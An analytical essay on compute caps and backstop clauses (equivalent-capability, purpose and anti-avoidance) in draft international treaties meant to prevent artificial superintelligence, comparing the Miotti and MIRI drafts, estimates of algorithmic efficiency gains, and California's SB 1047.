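# Capability-based backstops and general anti-circumvention clauses in draft AI treaties

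## Why a limit on computing power may need a second clause

Several groups have published draft treaties meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, before people know how to make it safe. No government has adopted one. Most of the drafts limit how much computation can be used to make an AI system. Such a limit is easy to state and fairly easy to inspect, but it restricts only an ingredient of dangerous AI, so a developer might obey it and still build what the treaty is meant to prevent. Some drafts therefore add a backstop, a clause meant to cover dangerous development that the limit misses. Whether a backstop protects against a real danger, and how much vagueness and inspection it adds, depends on how the limit works and where it fails.

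### What a compute cap counts

Developers train a modern AI system by having computers process a very large body of data and adjust, step by step, the billions of numbers that determine how the system behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP.

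A compute cap is a treaty limit on the total computation used in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; "the MIRI draft"), written by researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP. This is deliberately below current practice. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest runs at probably more than 10^26.

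Compute is practical to limit because a developer knows in advance how much a training run will use. The total follows from the size of the model and the amount of data, and a company about to spend millions on a run estimates it carefully for its own budget. Outsiders can check it too. Heim and Koessler point out that the owner of a data centre can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's code or data.

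Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. They think a single ASI anywhere could kill everyone, so for them a test of the finished system may come too late, although a regulator could accept such testing for most products. They also argue that a numerical limit avoids disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect because kilotons measure the explosion, which the treaty restricted, whereas FLOP measure the computation used in training rather than the system's capabilities.

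### Where the number and the danger part ways

Compute is a rather distant proxy for risk. More compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler accept all three correlations but consider none perfect, because some abilities appear to arrive in jumps and risk also depends on who uses a system and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as an initial filter to identify which models to examine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and argues that compute should not define the conditions for allowing a risky activity.

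Existing law mostly follows this advice. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP must notify, test and report. A treaty cap instead bans models above the line and applies much lighter controls below it. A model missed by a filter goes without an evaluation, but a model missed by the cap may mean that the treaty has failed.

Five gaps can open between the cap and capability.

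- Better algorithms and better data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations.
- Work done after the main training run, such as further training on a narrower task or letting the system compute for longer before it answers, can add a good deal of ability.
- A model can learn from the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) and so acquire ability that somebody else's compute paid for.
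- Developers can count operations in several ways, because no standard method exists and the total depends on which stages and which number formats they include.
- A method unlike today's might need so little computation that no workable cap would touch it.

Experts give conflicting advice on the second gap. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training improvements can be worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute, but they recommend counting only the main run, because later tuning usually uses about 1% as many operations and many downstream developers repeat it. That is sensible for a filter, but in a ban it would leave gains equivalent to as much as 20 times the training compute uncovered, so Scher and colleagues give post-training its own cap of 10^23 FLOP. They also narrow the counting gap with a conversion rule for low-precision arithmetic.

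Only some of these gaps involve evasion. Heim and Koessler think that compute is hard to circumvent, because with fixed algorithms a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, and they describe efficiency gains as natural progress. Both points seem right, but efficiency gains can still make a treaty's cap ineffective over time, even if every developer acts in good faith.

### How long a safety margin lasts

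Suppose that a cap sits 100 times below the compute at which systems become dangerous with today's methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, the margin lasts

t = ln 100 / ln g

years. At a threefold yearly gain that is about 4.2 years. After that a developer could reach the dangerous level without breaking the cap.

The figure of 100 is an assumption, because nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. With a cap of 10^24, it would put the dangerous level at 10^26, which the largest runs have probably already passed. Each further factor of ten in the margin adds 2.1 years at the threefold rate.

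The rate is also uncertain, though there is some evidence for it. The MIRI draft takes its threefold figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and co-authors at the research institute Epoch AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, restates the study's finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over that interval, the margin of 100 lasts between 2.5 and 8 years. The study stops in 2023 and covers only the main training run. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* adds that efficiency contributed less to progress over the decade than growth in compute did. A cap on compute therefore restricts what was then the larger driver of progress, but efficiency gains can continue.

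Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on one capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. They then compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, whose members share a training recipe but differ in size, and found that each 2.7-fold increase in compute added 0.168 points. Leading models were also gaining 0.297 points a year that compute did not explain. Achieving that yearly gain through compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

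The 0.168 figure is the weak point. The two older Llama families give yearly gains of fourfold and fivefold, while the newest gives twentyfold. The paper casts doubt on the twentyfold figure and reports a full range from 1 (no gain) to 50. It also excludes distilled models, because compute spent elsewhere would distort the relation between a model's own training and its capability. A cap on single training runs would also miss compute spent elsewhere.

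The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025, including post-training, and finds efficiency gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. Including post-training is right because a treaty has to deal with finished systems. But one objection in the discussion under the paper's forum copy is that benchmark scores overstate recent models' abilities, because developers tune for the tests and test questions leak into training data. Another reason for caution is that a catch-up rate describes how fast others reach an ability that somebody has already demonstrated, and under a working cap nobody would have demonstrated the dangerous ability.

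Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold from the falling prices of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli's paper, the newest of these, pools four estimates into a rate equivalent to 2.5-fold a year, but half the weight rests on the cost of running models rather than training them.

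| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | A margin of 100 lasts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | Gundlach, data and model size fixed |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | Tadepalli, four estimates pooled |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | Scher and colleagues, from 2012–2023 data |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | Ho and colleagues, central estimate |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | MIRI, low end |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | MIRI, high end |

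These estimates do not all measure the same thing, so averaging them would be a mistake. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change a result by nearly a factor of ten.

Algorithmic progress may not follow a smooth yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer behind today's language models. It also finds that the gains depend on scale. Over a decade in which efficiency is usually estimated to have improved 22,000-fold, the improvement at about 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20-fold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. Another change of that size would immediately reduce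 a 100-fold margin to about 14-fold, perhaps with little warning.

All these rates also come from a period of open research and fast-growing training runs. A treaty that restricted research, as the MIRI draft would, should slow the decline, but nobody has measured by how much. The slowdown would have to be large, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and even a 1.6-fold yearly gain compounds to a factor of about 12,000 over twenty years.

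### What a drafter can do about it

The simplest response to improving algorithms is to lower the cap. Cutting it to a third offsets one year of progress if efficiency triples annually, but only about three months if the sixtyfold estimate is right. Each cut also subjects more ordinary users to the limit. The MIRI draft begins monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about a week. Those chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect that if efficiency keeps improving, widespread consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

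A treaty can also provide for regular revision. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body, which sets definitions and thresholds, may change the cap immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs political approval. Revision should work well when progress is gradual and public, but it works badly when a laboratory keeps its best method secret, because the technical body cannot respond to an improvement it doesn't know about. Lowering the cap also does nothing about a dangerous system that already exists.

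Or the drafter can forbid particular evasions by name. The MIRI draft, for example, has a specific anti-circumvention clause that prohibits splitting a cluster of chips into pieces too small to count. Such a clause is easy to understand and inspectors know what to look for, but it covers only the evasions that the drafters thought of.

A backstop covers the cases these measures miss, and it can be used alongside all of them. It is usually a standard rather than a rule. A rule fixes its content in advance, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour or a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. A standard, such as a duty to drive carefully or a ban on "dangerous" training, leaves someone to judge case by case what it requires. Rules are easy to apply but also easy to circumvent. A standard is harder to circumvent, but the parties may not learn exactly what they agreed to until someone decides a dispute.

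There are three kinds of backstop:

- An equivalent-capability clause covers any system as capable as the forbidden ones, whatever compute went into it.
- A purpose clause covers an activity because of what it is for, not because it appears on a list or exceeds a number.
- An anti-avoidance clause covers arrangements that obey the letter of a limit but whose makers designed them to defeat it.

Equivalent-capability, anti-avoidance and purpose clauses do not all apply to the same cases. If a laboratory finds a much better algorithm in good faith and, well under the cap, trains a system as capable as the forbidden ones, an equivalent-capability clause applies. An anti-avoidance clause probably does not, since nobody arranged anything to defeat the limit, and whether a purpose clause applies depends on what the laboratory was trying to build. If a developer deliberately splits one illegal training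 run into two legal ones and ends up with a mediocre model, the anti-avoidance clause applies but the equivalent-capability clause does not.

Each kind of clause also lacks some of the advantages of a compute limit. An equivalent-capability clause depends on a system's capabilities, which nobody can predict before training and which tests of the finished system can measure inaccurately. Purpose and avoidance clauses can apply before a system is finished, but they require an inspector to establish what people intended, and records of chip use are at best indirect evidence of that.

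## What the published drafts say

Two of the published drafts are complete treaties built around a compute cap, and both forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. Miotti wrote the shorter one, which appears in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), while at the AI company Conjecture. It also bans outright any AI that reaches a certain level of ability. The other, the MIRI draft, bans superintelligence outright too, but it relies mostly on controls over chips, training methods and research.

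### The Miotti draft: a number and a separate ban

Article II of the Miotti draft sets two thresholds. States must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Between that level and the "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers may continue if they show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The lower threshold would affect many people, because the sixteen H100 chips that Scher and colleagues use as a reference point would pass it in about 18 hours.

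Miotti's ban applies to systems, whereas the MIRI draft caps each training run. Because Miotti counts all the compute required to develop a system, the compute from two runs that build one model is presumably added together, so a developer would gain little by splitting the work. But Miotti's ban is also much harsher on existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and under Miotti's Article II nobody could keep or use them. The MIRI draft would allow their continued use but limit further training on them.

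Miotti's definitions also contain an accidental loophole. They define a FLOP as a single-precision (32-bit) operation, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, the definition excludes nearly all the operations in such a run. I doubt any tribunal would accept that reading, but the parties shouldn't have to argue about it. The MIRI draft's conversion rule avoids the problem.

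The backstop, Article II.4, requires states to prohibit the development and use of human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI, which the draft treats as the same thing), ASI, and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI systems. It mentions no amount of compute, so a laboratory that reached human-level AI with 10^23 FLOP would put its government in breach. This is the closest clause in the two drafts to an equivalent-capability clause.

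Article II.4 is not quite a backstop for the compute cap, because it compares a system with people rather than with the systems that the cap forbids. Suppose a better algorithm lets a laboratory use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model as able as one that now takes 10^25. The cap was meant to stop models of that ability, with some margin of safety. Article II.4 applies only if the new model is human-level or "highly dangerous", so that margin can disappear without anyone breaching the treaty.

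Much then depends on the term "highly dangerous", which the draft does not define. Article I defines "dangerous artificial intelligence systems" to include any that pose "severe global or national security risks". If that definition also governs Article II.4, the test becomes the risk a system poses rather than its abilities. A system that can only design pathogens would then probably qualify. This makes the clause flexible, but two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a system qualifies, and the draft provides only for negotiation between them. It leaves the creation of an international agency to later talks.

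Article II.4 also covers fewer acts than the cap, because it applies only to development and use, while the cap extends to transfer and possession. A state that acquired a finished human-level system, trained elsewhere below the cap, and stored it would not breach II.4 as worded. Copying the longer list of acts from Article II.1 would fix this.

Inspection is a more serious problem. Article V requires a reporting system that lets others verify that nobody is using declared hardware to exceed the Moratorium Threshold. The draft has no matching procedure for the broader ban in Article II.4, so evidence of a breach would have to come from reports. States must tell the United Nations Security Council about suspected attempts to build highly dangerous systems, and developers must share evidence of dangerous capabilities.

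In Article III, Miotti describes both compute thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and expects dangerous AI to need less compute over time because of better algorithms and new ways of prompting. The parties would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, and the future agency could adjust both thresholds. Article II.3 bases the thresholds on compute "initially", which leaves room for a different measure later.

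Article XI.1 allows states to regulate by other criteria, such as benchmark scores, the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts), or particular dangerous capabilities. This is a permission rather than a backstop, so other states have no grounds for complaint if a state passes no such law. But the article does stop developers from arguing that complying with the treaty exempts them from stricter national rules.

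### The MIRI draft: superintelligence "by any means"

Article I of the MIRI draft prohibits a party from developing or deploying ASI "by any means", or seeking to, regardless of the compute used. Whether a party has developed ASI depends on the system's capability, but the ban on seeking to develop it depends on the project's purpose and so covers projects that fail. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement".

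Scher and colleagues explain the addition by comparing it with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Such wording does not cover accidental development. That may be tolerable for a weapon, but they think a single accidental ASI would be fatal, so they wanted a duty that does not depend on intent.

It is unclear whether the duty works as a general backstop, because the phrase "as described in this Agreement" ties it to activities that other articles describe. A government accused of materially advancing toward ASI could reasonably ask which article it had broken, and the accusation would be weak if it had broken none.

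This matters more because the MIRI draft defines ASI narrowly, as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Miotti's definition requires only that ASI exceed human performance in most or all domains. A system that did most intellectual work better than people, but could not destroy humanity, would therefore fall under Miotti's ban but not Article I of the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft also does not forbid AGI by name, although Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The treaty's other provisions have to cover any system that is not capable of destroying humanity.

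Article II.3 defines "dangerous AI activities" as those which "substantially increase the risk of an artificial superintelligence being created", including precursor steps. This definition is not the missing catch-all, because it does not by itself make anything illegal. It refers to Articles IV to IX for the full scope, which the technical body may elaborate and modify, and Article I does not use the term. The treaty uses the term as a ground for inspection. Credible information about dangerous AI activities can justify a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The vague wording is sensible here because the grounds for inspecting a site should be wider than the grounds for finding a breach.

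### What the presumption of a forbidden aim adds

An accuser has to prove an aim to show that somebody is seeking ASI. Article II.2(a) makes this easier by requiring the parties to assume that AI development aims to create ASI if it lacks explicit authorization from the technical body and violates the limits in Article IV. The draft gives the accused no way to rebut this assumption.

An unauthorized run above 10^24 FLOP already violates Article IV, but the presumption makes that breach more serious. The draft allows protective actions, up to military strikes, only against activities "aimed at" developing or deploying ASI. Under the presumption, an accuser who shows that the run was that large and unauthorized has also shown that aim.

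The presumption seems reasonable for a secret run far above the cap. A developer with an innocent reason for a large run could have asked first, because Article IV.4 lets the technical body authorize exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles and medicine. The presumption is harsher on a developer who exceeds the cap by mistake. Under Article IV, a government that discovers an excessive run must report and halt it, but the article does not say that doing so lifts the presumption. Governments might report more readily if it did.

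The presumption is no use against a project that stays within the limits. It has two conditions, no authorization and a violation of Article IV, and such a project does not meet the second. Three cases show where it stops:

- A laboratory secretly trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both conditions hold, and the parties must assume that it is seeking ASI.
- A laboratory trains with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and tells nobody. It is below the cap but has broken the duty to report and obtain approval, which begins at 10^22. Whether this violates a "limit" in Article IV or only a procedure is open to argument.
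- A laboratory finds a far better algorithm and trains with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, hoping to reach ASI. Article IV asks nothing of it, so the presumption does not apply.

A backstop is meant for cases like the third laboratory. The laboratory breaches Article I because it is seeking ASI, but the accuser must prove this without the presumption. The treaty makes proof easiest in cases that the cap already covers.

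The presumption may make this case worse. A lawyer for the third laboratory could argue that, since the treaty infers a forbidden aim from a violation of Article IV, compliance with Article IV implies a permitted one. The inference is invalid, but Article IV.3 gives it some support by letting parties conduct runs below 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval". The better reading is that such runs are exempt from oversight but must still comply with Article I. A drafter could settle the point by opening Article IV.3 with "Subject to Article I". The presumption itself would help here only if something other than scale triggered it, such as concealment or a false declaration.

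### What is left to catch a project within the limits

A party must report each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors from the United States and China must be physically present and approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only methods on the technical body's list, so they should see any surprising new algorithm before anyone runs it at this scale.

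If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can also halt a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. This is a capability-based control. It applies regardless of what the developer intended and can act on abilities that nobody predicted. Because it can halt a class of runs, the technical body can respond to a dangerous method wherever people use it. "Worrisome" is a very loose standard, but that does less harm in a power to pause than it would in the definition of a crime.

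This power ends when training ends. Article XIII lets the technical body test finished models from declared runs, and the results inform changes to the thresholds and to the limits on research. Neither article lets it withdraw a finished model that turns out to be dangerous. For example, if a lawful run produced a model that was alarmingly good at cyberattacks, the technical body could propose a lower cap for the next run, but the existing model would stay lawful unless it met the definition of ASI, which sets a very high bar. An express power to suspend the use of a tested model would close this gap without new inspections, since the testers already have access to the model.

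Training runs below 10^22 FLOP require no reports, approvals, approved methods or reviews. Scher and colleagues chose this figure because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless, but they accept that research progress could change this. If efficiency triples each year, a run just under 10^22 FLOP would match one done at the cap today in a little over four years, unless the technical body lowers the thresholds first. The body would have to lower them without evidence from the smallest runs, because Article XIII covers only declared runs.

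The protection at this level has to come from the ban on seeking ASI and from Article VIII, which restricts research. Article VIII covers only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification. It then gives examples, among them:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed;
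- distributed training methods that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities;
- training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV".

A division of the technical body decides which of this research to ban and which merely to monitor. The first example protects the cap against better algorithms. It applies according to the effect of the research, even if the researchers acted in good faith, and Article IX adds a duty to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. However, the words "significantly" and "dramatically" limit its reach. Ten successive improvements that each save 20% of the compute leave a developer needing about 11% of the original amount, and perhaps none of the ten would count as dramatic. The division could assess them together, but the draft does not require this.

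The wording on methods optimized to evade the thresholds is the draft's only anti-avoidance language about computation rather than chips. It adds little for large efficiency gains, which the example about reducing compute already covers, but it could matter for a method that moves work outside the definitions. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, so a technique that let a model learn a great deal without changing its parameters would not count toward the cap. Article VIII would restrict research on the technique if it were designed to avoid the cap, but this wording would not apply if the same, equally dangerous technique were designed to save electricity.

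Article VIII also restricts research but not every use of research findings. A developer who used a published method to train a model below 10^22 FLOP might argue that it had done no research. The list of approved methods would not cover that training run, since it applies only to larger ones.

The remaining anti-evasion clauses concern hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than sixteen H100s must be in a declared facility. Under Article V.2, smaller groups may stay outside declared facilities if they are not networked into a larger group, used for prohibited training, or "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring". Article V.3 contains the ban on splitting clusters and also forbids parties to conceal or reassign chips to escape the requirement. Inspectors can enforce these clauses by counting chips and tracing where they went.

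These provisions do not cover a group of chips that was small from the start. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, fifty times the level at which reporting begins. A developer who used them for one undeclared run of that size would break Article IV, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

The draft also does not forbid splitting training itself into smaller runs. It caps each run and does not say whether successive runs on one model count together. A developer could train the same model a hundred times with slightly less than 10^22 FLOP each time and reach almost 10^24 without reporting anything. An inspector could plausibly argue that the series is one run, since the definition covers "any computational process" that optimizes an AI's parameters, but a sentence adding together all training on one model would be much safer.

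Neither draft contains a general anti-avoidance clause. The MIRI draft names specific evasions involving chips and research methods, while the Miotti draft names none.

### How the versions of the MIRI draft differ

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an alternative version of the MIRI text, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its ban on ASI, definition of ASI and presumption are the same in substance, but it gives the technical body's work to a new International Superintelligence Agency. It also differs in the controls that would catch a project below the cap.

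The website version has weaker rules on training than the November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues. A developer reports a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though the agency can extend the time. The website version has no list of approved methods, but it includes the same power to pause a worrying run. Its definition of a chip group that must be declared counts computing capacity but not memory. The November 2025 text includes a memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training.

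*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much stricter on research. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capability or efficiency, significant or not. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and training methods optimized for consumer hardware. The November text has no such wording on consumer hardware and refers instead to methods optimized to evade the thresholds.

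I think the website's wording is easier to apply, because a reviewer can usually tell whether a method suits consumer hardware without asking why anyone wrote it. But the restriction also covers students who want to train a small model on a laptop. The November wording on evasion spares those students but requires the reviewer to establish a motive. I think it would be easier to get governments to sign.

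The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026 summarizes the same thresholds and research limits but refers readers to the longer paper for the treaty text.

### Other texts

Miotti names the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023) as models for his own proposal. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. Axios and Reuters reported further talks and a channel for AI incidents, but neither is a limit on training that a backstop could supplement.

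The table lists the clauses relevant to a backstop in the Miotti draft and the November 2025 MIRI text. The Executive Council is the MIRI draft's political body and initially consists of the United States and China.

| Clause | Kind | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti II.1–3 | Compute cap | A system above 10^24 FLOP | Each state; a future agency may adjust the number |
| Miotti II.4 | Close to an equivalent-capability clause, with an open-ended risk standard | Human-level AI, AGI, ASI or a "highly dangerous" system | Each state; negotiation if states disagree |
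| Miotti XI.1 | Permission for national rules | Any criterion a state chooses | Each state |
| MIRI I | Capability and purpose | Developing, deploying or seeking ASI | Executive Council |
| MIRI II.2(a) | Presumption of aim | Unauthorized development that violates Article IV | Executive Council |
| MIRI II.3 | Standard that can justify inspection | A substantial increase in the risk of ASI | Technical body elaborates it; Executive Council approves inspections |
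| MIRI IV.1 | Compute cap | A run above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Technical body may modify it, subject to veto |
| MIRI IV.2(e) | Capability-based power to pause | Worrying abilities or behaviour in a monitored run | Technical body |
| MIRI V.2–3 | Specific anti-circumvention | Splitting, concealing or rotating chips | Technical body coordinates monitoring; Executive Council finds breaches |
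| MIRI VIII.1(a) | Research limit based on effect | Large gains in capability or efficiency | Research division of the technical body |
| MIRI VIII.1(b) | Anti-avoidance, for research only | Methods optimized to evade the thresholds | Research division of the technical body |
| MIRI XIII | Review that can change the thresholds | Test results from declared models | Technical body, subject to veto |

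## Writing an equivalent-capability clause

Neither draft treaty forbids a system simply because it is as capable as those above the compute cap. Miotti's Article II.4 comes closest, but it compares the system with people. A drafter who wants an equivalent-capability clause must decide what the system must be equivalent to, how to measure equivalence, whether to judge it before or after training, and whether it leads to a ban or only a review. California's legislature and the European Union have both drafted such wording, though for laws much milder than a treaty ban.

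### Equivalent to what

The most concrete reference is a named model. A clause could cover any system at least as capable as a specified version of GPT-5, with specified tools and a specified amount of computing time per answer, since all of these affect performance. Testers would give both systems the same tasks, so somebody would have to keep a working copy of the reference model. Article II.1 of the Miotti draft forbids possession of any system above 10^24 FLOP, so that copy would be illegal unless the drafter added an exception.

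A clause can instead refer to the best model as of a fixed date, so that governments do not have to name a company's product in a treaty. But one model may be best at programming and another at biology, and laboratories have unreleased models, so the parties would still need an annex of models or scores.

A class of systems defined by compute and date, such as "systems trained with 10^24 FLOP by the methods of 2025", is the reference that follows the cap most closely. The clause needs the date because training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, training with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as training with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP did in 2022. Without a date, an accuser could pick the weakest model ever trained above the cap and claim that any newer system matching it is illegal. Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by 2025, so testers would still have plenty to compare.

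A drafter can also describe the forbidden ability directly, as both treaty drafts do, instead of using a reference model. The description then doesn't depend on anyone's product, but someone has to turn it into a test.

All these references set a fixed threshold, whereas a reference to "the most advanced models" sets one that rises as models improve. Suppose that testers score models on a single scale, that the best model scores 100 when the treaty begins, and that the top score rises by 10 points a year. Five years later, a clause covering systems that score 100 or more would still cover them, but a clause covering systems as capable as the most advanced models would cover only those scoring 150 or more. Under the second clause, a developer could then lawfully build a system scoring 120, which the same clause would have forbidden at the outset.

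Under a working treaty, the leading models stop advancing, so the reference stops too. It would start to rise again as soon as somebody broke the treaty or obtained an exemption, which would loosen the clause for everyone else. It would fall if the parties destroyed the strongest existing models, and the clause would then begin to cover systems that had been legal.

### What to measure, and when

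"As capable as" most naturally means general capability, measured for example by an average score over many tests. Deliberately doing badly on one test does little to lower an average, but an average can miss a small model trained only on biology that is very good at designing pathogens. A list of dangerous abilities would cover that model, but it would also cover some medical research software and miss any danger the drafters did not list. A list therefore seems better suited to deciding which systems need a review than which are illegal.

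Any test should measure what competent people can get a system to do with further tuning and tools. Otherwise a developer could skip the last stage of training, pass the test and complete that stage afterwards.

A system can't be tested before it is trained, so at that stage the clause has to rely on what a developer could reasonably expect. Acting on a forecast can prevent a dangerous system from being built, though the forecast may be wrong. Testing the finished system is more reliable, but Scher and colleagues think that for ASI it may come too late. A clause can use both, requiring permission when the developer expects a system to qualify and suspension when tests show that it does. A developer who made an honest but mistaken forecast would have to stop and report it, and would be punished only for carrying on.

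An equivalence clause that imposes a ban must be more precise than one that triggers a review, because its mistakes do more harm. A mistaken review takes some time and paperwork, but a mistaken ban can destroy a useful product or lead one government to accuse another of breaking a treaty. Both legal trials used a trigger rather than a ban, so they are good evidence about drafting but weak evidence about how an equivalence ban would work.

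### California's Senate Bill 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have required the developers of "covered models" to take precautions before training and to test for dangerous abilities afterwards. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as introduced, covered three groups of models:

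- models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations "in 2024";
- models that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks commonly used" to measure leading foundation models (large general-purpose models), as determined by industry practice and standards organizations;
- models with "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but with similar general capability otherwise.

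The wording on specific benchmarks was presumably meant to stop a developer from escaping the law by doing badly on one test. But the bill set no threshold for any benchmark, so it is unclear what a developer would have compared.

The words "in 2024" were also a problem because, read literally, they limited the compute threshold to models trained in that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, describes them as a drafting leftover that Wiener had agreed to remove. By then an amendment had rewritten the equivalence wording to cover a model whose training compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with one trained above 10^26 operations in 2024. The date was useful in this wording because it tied the comparison to the methods of one year.

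The new wording still made computing power part of the equivalence test. A laboratory with a better algorithm would probably have met the test, since a smaller amount of compute would now be "sufficiently large". But a developer that distilled a stronger model into a new one could have argued that its own compute did not make the new model capable. The phrase "whatever amount of computation was used" would work better in a treaty clause.

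Another difficulty was that nobody had a reference model to test. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations, so a developer would have had to compare a planned model with a hypothetical one. He argued that training compute predicts average performance well, but performance on any single task less well. If so, developers could have estimated a model's general capability fairly well but would have struggled to judge whether it posed a particular danger. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 operations would not have this problem, because models above that level already exist.

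A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that small models could be riskier than large ones. The objection about certainty is the strongest, and the Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed, asking who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". Obsolescence is mainly a problem for the fixed number, and the equivalence wording was included to address it. The point about small models is fair, but it counts against any general measure of capability, including compute alone.

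Uncertainty would have exposed developers to large penalties. By the committee's account, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill allowed for honest mistakes about safety. A developer who wrongly concluded that a model had no hazardous capability would still have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. A treaty could make the same allowance for honest mistakes about equivalence.

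The legislature then removed the equivalence wording. As amended on 5 June 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers could check both conditions from their own budgets, and small companies could be confident the law did not apply to them.

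But the cost condition works against the purpose of a backstop. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If the price halves, a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. Coverage therefore shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and training efficient enough to stay within $100 million is never covered, however capable the resulting model.

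Two weeks later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) tried to restore some flexibility. It accepted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause critical harm, and proposed that a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, should update the compute threshold from 2027. Only the legislature could change the $100 million condition. So the regulator could not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train, however low it set the compute threshold.

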